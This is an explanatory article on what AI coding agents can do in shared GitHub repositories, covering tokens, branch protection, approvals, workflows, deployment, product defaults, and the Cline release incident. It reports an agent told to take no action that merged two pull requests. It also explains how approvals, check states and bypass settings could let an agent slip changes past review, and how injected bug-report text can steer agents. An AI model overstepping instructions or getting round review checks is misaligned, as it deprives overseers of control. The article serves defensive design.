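# What AI coding agents may do in shared code repositories: pushing, approving, merging and deploying

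## How a code change reaches users, and who must permit each step

An AI coding agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by editing code, running commands and using a code-hosting platform. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and the agent version of GitHub Copilot. A local agent runs on a developer's machine, usually with the developer's credentials, while a cloud agent runs on a provider's machines, often under its own account. Both work on code in a team's shared repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. Most teams host their repositories on a platform such as GitHub or GitLab.

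Code-hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab were designed for accounts that belong to a person or to a simple script with a narrow job. Agents now submit changes through these platforms in large numbers, so teams must decide which steps between an edit and a live product an agent may take alone. The answer depends on many platform features, which are illustrated below with examples from GitHub. GitLab's terminology differs slightly.

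### From edit to production

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. One line of its code tests whether the total is greater than 50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. The fix takes one character, and a developer asks an agent to make it.

The agent starts a branch, a separate version of the code that it can change without affecting the main version. It edits the line of code and saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a message and a unique identifier. If the agent runs on a local machine, nobody else can see any of this yet. It then pushes the branch, which copies the commit to the repository on the platform. Pushing to a side branch normally doesn't affect the shop's customers, though pushing straight to the main branch might.

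To push, the agent must prove that it acts for an account with permission to push. Programs usually do this with an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password and carries a set of permissions. GitHub's older "classic" tokens cover every repository their owner can open and can last forever (GitHub, 2022). The fine-grained tokens GitHub introduced in 2022 expire, cover only some of the owner's repositories and offer more than 50 separate permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write. A developer could issue one that reads bug reports but not code. An agent that uses a developer's broad classic token can do much of what the developer can do, including in repositories that have nothing to do with delivery charges.

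The next step is the pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), a proposal to bring the changes on one branch into another. Its page shows the altered line beside the old one, and colleagues can comment, request changes or approve there. The platform stores rather little about each approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a case study of a London fintech startup, lists an account, a revision of the code, a state and a time.

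Meanwhile, the platform runs workflows, which are automated jobs, such as tests or a build, that start when code changes. Running them on every change is called continuous integration (CI). One test might place a £50 order and confirm that delivery is free. Each job reports its result, such as success or failure, as a status check on the pull request.

Merging adds the commit to the main branch. A person can merge by clicking a button, and a program can send the same instruction. If someone has turned on auto-merge for a pull request, the platform merges it as soon as all the conditions are met. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, anyone with write permission can turn this on, provided the repository allows auto-merge. Busy teams may instead use a merge queue, which tests each change against the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it before merging.

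Customers still pay for delivery until deployment, which puts the new version into production, the system they rely on. Some teams deploy automatically on every merge, while others make the deployment job wait until certain conditions are met. On GitHub, a deployment job can refer to an "environment" with its own conditions. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes the main ones: which branches may deploy, a delay of up to 30 days, and a list of up to six people or teams, one of whom must approve. The job cannot read the passwords and keys stored in the environment until a reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy", the button described in GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. By default, though, administrators can bypass these conditions and force a deployment.

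### What branch protection requires

Branch protection lets a repository's administrators set conditions that a change must meet before a branch accepts it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new protection rule blocks deletion of the branch and force pushes, which overwrite its history. Almost all other protections are off until the team turns them on. Branch protection is not available for private repositories on GitHub's free plan for individuals or organisations.

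The most important setting here is the required approval, a favourable review that must be on record before the platform allows a merge. Administrators set how many approvals are needed, and only reviews from accounts with write permission count. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection unless the team has restricted that power.

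Approvals also go out of date. If a colleague approves the one-character fix and the agent then pushes a second commit that alters the tax calculation, the approval still counts by default. A team can choose to have approvals dismissed whenever the changes under review differ from what the reviewer saw. A milder option is to require that someone other than the last person to push approve the latest push. GitHub calls dismissal the safer choice for teams worried about unapproved code being added to an approved pull request. The risk is greater with auto-merge on, because a push turns auto-merge off only if it comes from an account *without* write permission. If the team has adopted neither rule, an agent with write permission could push the tax change after the approval, and the platform would merge it once the checks passed.

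A required check passes if its result is success, neutral or skipped, so a job can meet the requirement without running its tests. Any person or program with write permission can also set the state of any check, unless the team has specified which app must report it.

Teams that care who approves a change, as well as how many people do, can name code owners. A file called CODEOWNERS matches parts of the repository to people or teams, and branch protection can require approval from an owner of the files a pull request changes. If several owners are listed for the same files, approval from one is enough. The platform uses the version of CODEOWNERS on the branch that would receive the change, so a pull request cannot change who must review it, though it can propose new owners for later pull requests. GitHub's *About code owners* therefore advises teams to give the CODEOWNERS file an owner too.

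Bypass permission is the power to merge despite branch protection, or to change or suspend it. By default, GitHub's restrictions do not apply to administrators, or to custom roles with permission to bypass them, unless a team turns on a further setting. Rulesets, a newer form of branch protection, let a team grant bypass permission to chosen roles, teams or GitHub Apps, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on the platform, so software can hold bypass permission too. Anyone who can edit a ruleset can change its rules, add names to its bypass list or temporarily disable it, as GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* explains.

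The rules on a protected main branch can be strict or loose. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* are near the strict end. They require at least one approval, dismissal of stale approvals, a fresh approval of the last push and passing checks. Nobody may bypass the pull request, but review by code owners is optional. A repository can also have a protected branch that needs no approval from anyone.

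### The rights an agent can hold

An agent can hold any of seven rights along this route.

| Right | What it does | What GitHub can put in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Copies commits to a branch on the platform | Limits on who can push; a rule that changes arrive by pull request |
| Open a pull request | Proposes the change for a target branch | Permissions on the account or token |
| Start workflows | Runs tests, builds or other jobs | Limits on which workflows run and what their tokens permit |
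| Approve | Adds a review that may count towards the required number | Write permission; code-owner and last-push rules |
| Merge | Brings the change into the target branch | Required approvals and checks; a merge queue |
| Deploy | Puts the new version into production | Required reviewers; a delay; limits on branches |
| Change the protection settings | Alters or suspends the conditions for a merge | Administrator permission or a special role |

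The table lists these rights separately, but GitHub grants several of them together. Anyone with write permission to a repository can push to unprotected branches, submit approvals that count, set check results, switch on auto-merge and edit the CODEOWNERS file wherever branch rules allow. Narrowing a token's permissions helps only partly. Manji notes that the permission to open pull requests on GitHub is also the permission to submit reviews, so a team that wants an agent to propose changes but never approve them cannot do this by restricting the token and has to write a rule about whose approvals count.

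The credential used for a push can also change which workflows it starts. GitHub gives each running workflow a temporary token, and to prevent endless loops, most actions taken with that token don't start further workflows. The same actions taken with a personal token or a GitHub App's token can start them, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit about agents on GitHub.

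### Three senses of "may"

"The agent may not merge" can be a statement about credentials, about the platform or about instructions, and people slide between these easily.

An agent's credentials determine which actions it can complete. If its token has no write permission, it cannot merge changes anywhere, because the limit is attached to the identity the agent uses.

Platform rules block specific actions in specific places. For example, branch protection on the main branch prevents every account it applies to from merging unapproved changes there, even if the account has broad permissions. The rule doesn't affect branches it doesn't cover, and it no longer blocks a merge once its conditions are met.

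An agent's instructions are text, either the developer's prompt or a file of project rules that the agent reads when it starts. They influence what the agent tries to do, but they don't remove permissions from its token or add conditions that a change must meet to enter the branch.

In the delivery example, the developer might tell the agent to open a pull request and stop there. The agent holds the developer's token, which has permission to merge, but the main branch requires one approval. Until a colleague approves, the platform blocks the merge and the developer's instruction forbids it. After the approval, only the instruction forbids it. Manji describes roughly this position at the startup Bashi AI, where agents worked through the technical lead's account. An agent told to research, report and take no action merged two pull requests, which its credentials had allowed all along.

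### When an agent is tool-like

People who call a coding agent "just a tool" usually mean that someone else makes the decisions. The claim can be checked one step at a time. An agent acts like a tool at a given step when a person decides on that step before it takes effect.

The agent in the example might push its branch without asking anyone, then wait for a developer to read the fix and merge it. It is tool-like for the merge but not for the push, which seems right because the push only put a proposal where others could see it.

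If the developer reads the fix and switches on auto-merge, the platform may merge it an hour later with nobody watching. The agent still counts as tool-like, because a person decided on that merge beforehand, provided the merged code is the code the developer saw. A standing policy to merge whatever passes the tests does not qualify, because the person who chose the policy did not decide on each merge. A delay before deployment does not qualify either, because people can intervene but nobody has to decide. Where every merge triggers a deployment with no further approval, the decision to merge must also serve as the decision to deploy.

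The definition is easy to meet because it requires a person to decide, but not to look closely. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, a study of pull requests from five agent products, Chung and Hassan (2026) distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability for the code after it is merged. A team can be accountable for a change that no person endorsed. Tool-likeness concerns only endorsement. The study also separates who starts a piece of work from who authorises its merge, so an agent that starts every task on its own initiative can still be tool-like for every merge.

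Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their levels became a standard scale. Chung and Hassan put code-completion assistants at levels 2 to 3, where the computer suggests and the person chooses. They see agents moving towards level 5, where the computer acts after a person approves, or level 6 and above, where it acts autonomously. On that reading, an agent is tool-like at level 5 or lower. In a repository, each step needs its own level, because the same agent may push autonomously (level 6) but merge only after a person approves (level 5).

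### The argument that a required approval keeps the agent a tool

Much of the case for letting agents loose in repositories rests on the merge. Microsoft's training unit gives a typical version. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in one repository and on a separate branch, and it neither opens nor merges a pull request automatically, which "keeps the final decision in human control". Spelled out for agents in general, the argument has four premises:

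1. The agent affects the running product only through the protected branch.
2. Nothing enters that branch without approval.
3. The approval is a person's decision.
4. The agent cannot change the rule.

If all four hold, the agent can only propose changes. Any change it makes to the product must pass through the protected branch, which requires an approval that a person has decided to give, and the agent cannot remove this requirement. This is true even if the agent writes all the code and chooses its own tasks.

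Each premise depends on different facts. The claim about the route to the product depends on credentials and deployment, such as whether the agent holds keys to the live system or whether code on another branch can deploy. The claim that nothing enters without approval depends on the branch's settings and which accounts they bind. "Approval" must also mean approval of the version that enters, or the late tax change would get in without being approved while the premise remained technically true.

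No setting described above establishes that a person made the decision to approve a change. The platform checks that an approval came from an eligible account, and GitHub's own AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count. Whether the agent can change the rule depends on who holds administrator and bypass permissions, including any that the agent borrows from a developer, and on who controls files such as CODEOWNERS.

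A human merge requirement can mean that a person must approve a change, that a person must perform the merge, or both. The argument depends only on the approval. If an agent merges a change that a person has just approved, it is carrying out that person's decision, and all four premises can still hold. The argument also doesn't assume that the agent is harmless before the merge. Its conclusion covers only the running product, while pushing a branch or starting a workflow can affect test machines or any secrets they hold.

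## Pushing code and opening pull requests

Pushing is usually the first right a team gives a cloud agent, because the agent cannot hand over its work without it. If the agent pushes the £50 delivery fix to its own branch, colleagues can read the commit or ignore it, and opening a pull request from that branch moves no code. If the agent pushes the same commit straight to the main branch, the shop's code changes at once, before anyone can comment, unless branch protection blocks the push.

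People can usually open pull requests in a public repository without permission to push to it. They make a copy (a fork) under their own account, push changes there and propose them to the original project. An agent working for an outsider can do the same, so it can take up the time of maintainers who never gave it any permission. Maintainers therefore have to consider both which branches their own team's agents can change and how many pull requests other people's agents open.

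Administrators can let software bypass branch protection. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced an "exempt" status that administrators can give to roles, teams or GitHub Apps. A standard bypass requires an explicit action and leaves prominent audit signals, while an exempt account skips the rules silently. GitHub recommends the status for trusted, high-volume automation such as migration bots. Coding agents also produce many changes, and an exempt agent with write permission could push to a protected main branch as if it were unprotected.

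### What Copilot cloud agent may do

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, has tighter limits than most accounts that can push. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can change only the repository its task belongs to. It works on one branch at a time, opens at most one pull request per task and stops after 59 minutes.

The agent doesn't choose its branch either. In documentation from June 2026, GitHub says the agent normally gets a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/` and can push only to that branch. When someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. It cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly and has only a simple push operation. So even if hidden text in a bug report led the agent to try to overwrite the main branch, it should have no command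 for doing so.

Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and comments from anyone else never reach it. Otherwise a stranger could steer an account that can push to a public project. A smaller problem was that the agent could treat a collaborator's passing remark as an instruction. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), an update from August 2025, fixed this by having the agent make changes only when someone with write access explicitly mentions @copilot.

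Automations start the agent without a person assigning each task, either on a schedule or when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue. By default, events from people without write access don't trigger them, but a team can change this, and an outsider's text may then enter the prompt of an agent that can push. To limit the damage, GitHub lets the team choose which tools each automation can use. It also attributes the work to the automation's creator, who cannot approve the resulting pull request. A developer who asks Copilot directly for a pull request cannot approve it either.

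Whether Copilot opens the pull request itself depends on where the task starts. If a developer assigns it an issue, it soon opens a draft pull request without further instruction, according to GitHub's troubleshooting guide. It also does so for tasks sent from outside tools such as Slack, Jira and Teams. For tasks started on GitHub's website, Copilot can work on a branch until the developer is satisfied with the changes and creates the pull request, or the developer can ask for one in the prompt. Microsoft tells learners that Copilot doesn't create pull requests automatically, but that is true only of tasks started on the website.

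The agent cannot mark its draft pull requests ready for review, approve them or merge them. By default, GitHub also does not run workflows on the agent's pull requests until a person approves them.

These limits apply to the cloud agent, and other Copilot products have different ones. Copilot's code reviewer can approve pull requests if a team allows it, but this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a desktop app with Agent Merge, a feature that monitors a pull request, fixes failing checks, responds to feedback and can merge once the user's conditions are met. The user chooses how much of this it does.

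Choosing the merge option is like turning on auto-merge, except that the agent may rewrite the code between the user's decision and the merge. If nobody looks at the final version, the user has agreed to merge code they haven't seen, and the agent isn't acting as a tool in that merge.

### From a second pull request to a direct push

Copilot used to keep its work more separate from the developer's. Suppose a developer opens a pull request with the delivery fix, then asks Copilot in a comment to add a test for an order of exactly £50. In October 2025, Copilot would have opened a second pull request targeting the developer's branch. The original pull request would have stayed unchanged until the developer merged Copilot's into it.

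In *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), a changelog entry of 24 March, GitHub announced that Copilot no longer had to open a second pull request to change an existing one. According to GitHub's instructions for the feature, Copilot now pushes commits directly to the existing pull request's branch by default and then requests a review, and developers who want a separate pull request have to ask for one. At the time of the March change, the feature didn't work for pull requests from forks.

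Previously, a person had to accept the test before it was added to the fix, so the agent was tool-like for that step. Now the agent adds the test as soon as it finishes, and the only merge left is the one into the main branch. Copilot requests another review, but a colleague's earlier approval of the fix may still count, depending on the team's rule on stale approvals.

About a week later, on 1 April, GitHub added the option for the agent to work on a branch without a pull request, according to *GitHub Weekly Changelog Deep Dive* (shinyay, 2026). The *Deep Dive* calls this a fundamental shift from a workflow in which everything went through pull requests. Developers can now inspect the agent's branch, ask for more changes and decide whether to open a pull request. They can also ask for a plan before the agent writes any code.

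Both changes avoid unnecessary pull requests. They also make pull requests a poorer measure of Copilot's work, because some of it now goes into a developer's pull request as commits and some stays on its branch.

### Claude Code in the cloud and in GitHub Actions

Anthropic's Claude Code can run in a cloud session, inside a repository's workflows or on a developer's machine. In a cloud session, it works much like Copilot on GitHub's website. When Claude reaches a stopping point, it pushes its branch, and the user then reviews the changes, comments on them or creates a pull request, according to Anthropic's introductory guide.

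The user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine where Claude works, at least in the environments that Anthropic hosts. A proxy outside the machine adds them to each request, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but Claude can still misuse the access, for example by pushing code by mistake.

Claude has more freedom when a user turns on an option called auto-fix for a pull request. Claude is then notified of failed checks and new review comments. If it is confident of a fix that doesn't conflict with earlier instructions, it pushes the change and then explains it. An ordinary review comment can trigger auto-fix, whereas Copilot cloud agent waits for an explicit mention before it acts on a comment. By turning auto-fix on, the user allows such pushes in general, and nobody decides on each one.

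In a GitHub workflow, a developer calls Claude by writing @claude in an issue or pull request. By default, Claude commits its changes to a new branch and posts a link to a page where the developer can open the pull request. Claude cannot approve pull requests or merge branches. According to Anthropic's setup instructions, the app behind it needs permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests. GitHub uses the same permission for opening and reviewing pull requests, as Manji pointed out. The token alone would therefore allow approvals, so the ban on them must come from how Anthropic built the integration. If a team lets Claude run arbitrary shell commands in the workflow, which is off by default, Claude might be able to get around the ban.

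The table compares these products with a local agent that uses a developer's token. The Copilot entry is based on GitHub's documentation from June 2026, and the entry for Claude's cloud sessions is based on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. The entry for Claude in GitHub workflows is based on undated guides.

| Agent | Account or credential | Branches it can push to | Who opens the pull request | Approval and merging |
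|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot is the author of its commits, with the requester as co-author | A new `copilot/` branch, or the branch of the pull request where someone mentions it | Copilot, for issues and outside tools; on GitHub's website, the user or Copilot on request | It can do neither |
| Claude Code, cloud session | The user's GitHub connection, through a proxy | Its own branch; with auto-fix, also the branch of the pull request it watches | The user, from the session | Anthropic leaves the review to the user |
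| Claude Code, GitHub workflow | The Claude GitHub App | A new branch by default | The user, through a link | It can do neither |
| Local agent with a developer's token | The developer's account | Any branch the developer can push to | The agent can | It can do whatever the token and branch protection allow the developer |

### A local agent with a developer's token

The local agent is the difficult case because GitHub records only the developer's account, which makes the agent's actions hard to tell from the developer's afterwards. Even a fine-grained token applies to whole repositories, so one that lets the agent push the delivery fix to a side branch also lets it push to the main branch, unless branch protection prevents this.

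Suppose the shop's main branch has no protection and every change to it deploys automatically. One push from the agent would release its fix to customers without anyone else seeing it. If the team requires a pull request with one approval, GitHub rejects the push. But if the developer is an administrator and the team hasn't applied the rules to administrators, the agent can bypass them too. The same agent with the same prompt may therefore be more restricted on a junior developer's laptop than on the technical lead's.

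The developer can add a check before the push leaves the laptop. Copilot's command-line tool asks permission before it changes files or runs commands, and it works only within the current directory, according to GitHub's *Application card*. A developer who gets a prompt before each push decides whether it goes ahead, so the agent is tool-like for that step. The directory limit protects other files on the laptop but does much less to restrict pushes, because a push from the project's directory can still reach any branch on GitHub that the token and branch rules allow.

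Network restrictions can stop a push even when the token is valid. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, Claude Code runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The user asks Claude to write a short script and push it, then gives it a personal access token. The push fails because the sandbox allows only read access to GitHub by default, and a proxy blocks the attempt. A team could use the same kind of restriction to limit an agent that has a powerful token. The tutorial also shows how easily an agent can get such a token, since the user just pastes it into the chat.

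Some cloud agents also act with their user's authority. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the company's Vibe Code Web agent pushes branches and opens pull requests with a token that acts for the user. The agent can do only what both the user's permissions and those of Mistral's GitHub App allow, so it can never do more than its user and may be able to do less. Even if both allow pushing, whether the agent can push to the main branch still depends on that branch's protection rules.

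### The growth in proposals

Pull requests have multiplied since coding agents arrived. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million a month in 2026. GitHub reported in June that monthly commits had nearly doubled in a year to more than 1.4 billion.

These totals include work by people, agents and older kinds of bot, so they don't show how much of the growth comes from agents. They also leave out pull requests that maintainers rejected or never got to, which take up reviewers' time too. Counting agents' pull requests by account name would miss most local agents, since their work appears under developers' names. GitHub gives companies a count of merged pull requests that Copilot cloud agent created, but this covers only one product.

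The effect on maintainers is clearer. GitHub explains that opening a pull request is easier than ever, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long submitted batches of pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews, and that AI accelerated this. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw, another open-source project, said its maintainers had built their own bots to fight spam.

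### Projects that restrict proposals

Some projects now refuse AI-written code outright. On 10 April 2026, a commit to SDL, a software library for games and other multimedia programs, added a refusal of AI contributions to the template that contributors see when they open a pull request (Gordon, 2026, *policy*). It also added an AGENTS.md file, a common place for instructions to coding agents. Neither prevents anyone from submitting AI-written code, so the policy relies on contributors, or their agents, to respect it.

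SQLite, a widely used database engine, added an AGENTS.md file in May. Willison (2026) reported in *sqlite AGENTS.md* that the file originally stated that SQLite "does not (currently) accept agentic code". A later edit removed "(currently)" to strengthen the statement.

The practical change is smaller than it sounds, because SQLite takes very little outside code from anyone. Its source is in the public domain, and SQLite explains in its README that code from a pull request might carry a copyright. The GitHub repository is also just a mirror of the official one, which the developers manage with a different version-control system called Fossil. So even before the new statement, an agent could hardly have got code into SQLite by opening a pull request on GitHub.

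SQLite still accepts bug reports from agents if the reports include a test case that reproduces the problem, and it welcomes patches that demonstrate a possible fix. Its developers may read a concise pull request as a proof of concept, then write the change themselves. This uses the agent almost purely as a tool, to supply evidence for code that a person writes.

Bug reports can still overwhelm a project that refuses code contributions. Willison describes SQLite's forum as flooded with AI-generated bug reports of varying quality. In May, SQLite (2026) set up a separate forum for reports generated by AI agents or older automated bug-finding software. Many of the reports seem to have been useful, because Willison saw SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, resolving them with a flurry of commits.

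In February, GitHub (2026) added settings that let a repository turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from people with write access. It suggested turning them off for mirrors and restricting them when a project needs tighter control over who submits changes. Both settings shut out careful outside contributors along with careless ones.

In June, GitHub (2026) added a less restrictive option, which lets maintainers cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until one is closed or merged, although maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list. GitHub extended the caps to all of an organisation's repositories in August (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Drafts didn't count at first, so agents that open their pull requests as drafts could exceed the caps. GitHub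 has since let maintainers include drafts.

Pull requests from Copilot or any other AI agent count towards the cap of the person the agent works for. Someone with a cap of three can run twenty agents, but must choose which three results to put forward or let an agent choose. GitHub hopes the cap will make contributors more selective. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again.

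The caps apply no matter who or what wrote the code, so maintainers don't have to prove that a contributor used AI. People with write access are exempt, so agents working for them can still open any number of pull requests. A cap on one project's pull requests also doesn't stop someone from sending a few to each of several hundred projects. GitHub is exploring ways to detect that pattern, including limits on how fast one account can open pull requests across repositories.

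## Running automated tests and build workflows

When a pull request arrives, the platform may start workflows that download, build and run the proposed code before anyone reviews it. Suppose the agent that fixes the £50 delivery rule also adds a test for an order of exactly £50. The test job then runs the agent's version of the shop, the new test and any build scripts the agent changed, all from an unapproved branch.

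This code's access depends on the credentials its job has. Every job gets a temporary token, and a team may also give it secrets, such as a password for a test database or a key for publishing releases. Until February 2023, the token could read and write by default. GitHub called this too permissive and made the token read-only by default for new enterprises and independent organisations, but it didn't change the setting for existing ones. A new organisation inside an older enterprise inherits that enterprise's setting. The same workflow file can therefore give a job more access in one company than in another, unless the file sets the permissions itself.

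Starting a workflow is a separate right because the workflow runs code with the job's permissions, even if the account that started it cannot push to the main branch. The argument that a required approval keeps the agent a tool depends on the assumption that the agent affects the running product only through the protected branch. That assumption is false if a test job can publish a release.

"The agent runs the tests" can mean that the agent runs them in its own environment, that its push starts the repository's workflows, or that the agent itself runs as a job inside a workflow.

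### Tests in the agent's own environment

Before Copilot cloud agent asks for a review, it runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags likely errors and untidy code. It also scans for security problems, gets comments from Copilot's code reviewer and tries to fix any problems these checks find, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026). The agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after the session. By default, a firewall stops this environment from connecting to unauthorised hosts.

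Copilot's agent cannot read the secrets that a team stores for its workflows. In a guide for companies, GitHub explains that teams must store any keys meant for Copilot separately, as secrets for agents. GitHub also recommends running sessions on its own machines, because each session then gets a fresh one. A company that uses its own machines should choose ones that last for a single job.

Nobody has to approve these tests, and approval would add little because the agent can already run commands in that environment. The agent can also run them in a repository that has no workflows. In November 2025, GitHub made Copilot's agent available to organisations that have turned off GitHub Actions, the platform's system for running workflows (GitHub, 2025).

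Tests run in the agent's own environment can't always replace the repository's workflows, though. A test that needs the database password will fail there unless the team also gives the agent that password.

### Approving workflow runs

When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes to one, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project and holds the repository's workflows until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". The rule dates from 2021, when GitHub began holding workflows on pull requests from first-time contributors until a collaborator approved them. That hold no longer applies to people once they stop being first-time contributors, but by default GitHub holds workflows every time Copilot pushes.

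GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the person who clicks should first read the proposed changes and be comfortable running them. It also tells them to be especially alert to edits in `.github/workflows/`, the folder that defines what the jobs do. An edit there could turn a test job into something else.

This click makes the agent tool-like for starting workflows, because a person decides whether to start each run. It doesn't indicate whether the change should be merged. Anyone with write access can click, including the developer who asked Copilot for the change, even though that developer's approval wouldn't count towards the merge.

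Reviewers often wait for the tests to pass before they read a change, but the approval requirement means someone has to read it before the tests can start. If a test fails and Copilot pushes a correction to the pull request, a person must by default approve another run to find out whether it works. This includes fixes requested through the button described in GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026), which hands a failed job to Copilot to investigate in its own environment and push a fix.

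On 13 March 2026, GitHub added a repository setting that removes this wait. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that requiring approval delays teams who want to know whether Copilot's work passes its tests, and that some may prefer to iterate quickly despite the risks. Approval is still required by default, and only a repository administrator can change this. GitHub warns administrators that without approval, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its workflow secrets.

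Each repository's administrator can choose whether the agent's workflow runs need approval, so GitHub advises company owners to tell administrators in advance which setting they prefer. Once an administrator turns off the approval requirement, workflows run without anyone approving each one. The agent is then no longer tool-like in starting workflows, even if a person still approves every merge.

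Turning off the approval requirement also removes a safeguard on Copilot's automations. A pull request from one automation could trigger another, and GitHub relies on the approval to stop workflows from running automatically in such a chain.

Holding workflows back also carries risks. Until June 2026, pull requests from github-actions[bot], the account behind the workflows' temporary token, couldn't start workflows. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) points out that people could therefore accidentally merge these pull requests without any tests having run, at least where the team hadn't made those tests a required check. A person with write access can now approve the runs, as they can for Copilot's pull requests.

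Whether a workflow needs approval depends on which account pushes the code, so a local agent that uses a developer's token starts workflows without approval. The default therefore restricts Copilot but not a local agent, which may have far wider permissions.

### The same pull request in two repositories

Suppose the delivery rule belongs to a checkout library that other shops install from a public registry. The agent's pull request contains the one-character fix and the new test, but the agent has also misread the bug report and changed a build script to publish the library once the tests pass. An administrator has turned off workflow approval.

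In a repository whose test job has no access to secrets, the job starts when the agent pushes and runs with a read-only token. The tests pass, but a publishing command then fails because the registry requires a key that the job doesn't have, and the team loses a few minutes of machine time.

Even this job can do harm. Code in a workflow can contact any host by default, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how GitHub secures agents in workflows. If the repository were private, a bad change could send its source code to an outside host. That might be a serious leak, but it wouldn't change the software that the other shops run.

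Now suppose that a single job tests the library and publishes its releases, so the tests can access the publishing key. The same push releases the agent's version, and other shops can install it within minutes, even though the main branch still contains the old delivery rule and the pull request lacks its required approval. If the administrator had left workflow approval on, the outcome would depend on whether whoever approved the run noticed the altered build script.

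The March setting is therefore a reasonable convenience where tests have no access to secrets, but a poor idea where they can publish. In that case, it is better to move publishing into a separate job and keep its key in a GitHub environment that requires a reviewer. The tests could then run on every push without manual approval, while a person would still approve each release.

### Agents that run inside workflows

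An agent can also do the work of a workflow. For example, a team might set up an agent to sort bug reports whenever somebody opens an issue, or to investigate failed tests every night. Approving workflow runs helps little here, because the team has usually reviewed the workflow file already but can't review in advance what the agent will decide to do during a run.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which is in public preview, runs a coding agent inside an automated workflow. A team describes the automation in plain language, and an extension turns the description into an ordinary workflow. According to GitHub, the agent can be Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI or Copilot's command-line tool.

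By default, everything in a GitHub workflow has the same access. GitHub considers this useful for predictable scripts but risky for agents, which read text from strangers and choose their actions as they run. The company therefore designed the product assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

By default, the agent can only read from the repository, according to GitHub's guide to permissions. It doesn't receive secrets, and even the key for its own language model stays in a separate proxy. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent has to file a request. After the agent has stopped, separate steps check the request against the actions the team allowed, remove any secrets from the text and then carry it out. A team can also cap the number of actions, for example at three pull requests per run.

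These pull requests are drafts by default, and the agent cannot override the team's choice. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* adds that the system refuses changes to certain files unless the team permits them. These include the files that list the project's dependencies, the agent's own instructions, and everything in the `.github/` folder, which holds the workflows and often the CODEOWNERS file. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot change the rule that restrains it, and this restriction protects that assumption.

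Pull requests from agentic workflows don't start the repository's tests automatically. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that a team can get around this by supplying a second token, which the system uses to push an empty commit. GitHub then starts the workflows as it would for any other push. This is much the same choice as turning off approval for Copilot, and a team should first check what its test jobs can access.

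Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Code GitHub Action, leaves more of these decisions to the team. In Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the example workflow for answering @claude mentions has write access to code, issues and pull requests. Another example, for automatic code reviews, has only read access to all three.

By default, Claude uses a token from the Claude GitHub App instead of the workflow's own, so the workflow's permissions don't determine what Claude can do. Several Claude products share that app, so its permissions go beyond what the Action needs and include write access to workflows. GitHub doesn't let a team accept only some of these permissions. A team that wants tighter limits can create its own app with access only to code, issues and pull requests.

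Commits pushed with a workflow's temporary token don't start other workflows. If a team's tests don't run on Claude's commits, Anthropic advises letting Claude push as the app instead.

The Action's other defaults are stricter. Only people with write access to the repository can trigger it through an issue or pull request, and it rejects bots unless the team lists them. When Claude runs automatically from a plain-text prompt, it cannot use a shell or GitHub's API until the team grants it those tools. Reusable sets of instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, can include their own tool permissions, so a team should check those too.

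### The Cline release of February 2026

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, relaxed two of these defaults in December 2025, when they added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The workflow could write to issues but could only read the code.

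On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The party used a publishing token that Rizwan traces to a weakness in the bug-report workflow. The tool itself was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later, according to the advisory in OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

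The release required no commit or merge. When the maintainers checked the main branch, they traced every commit to an authorised team member or a reviewed outside contribution, but users had still received a version that the team never meant to release. The harm was small because whoever held the token added something harmless. The merge process would not have stopped a worse addition.

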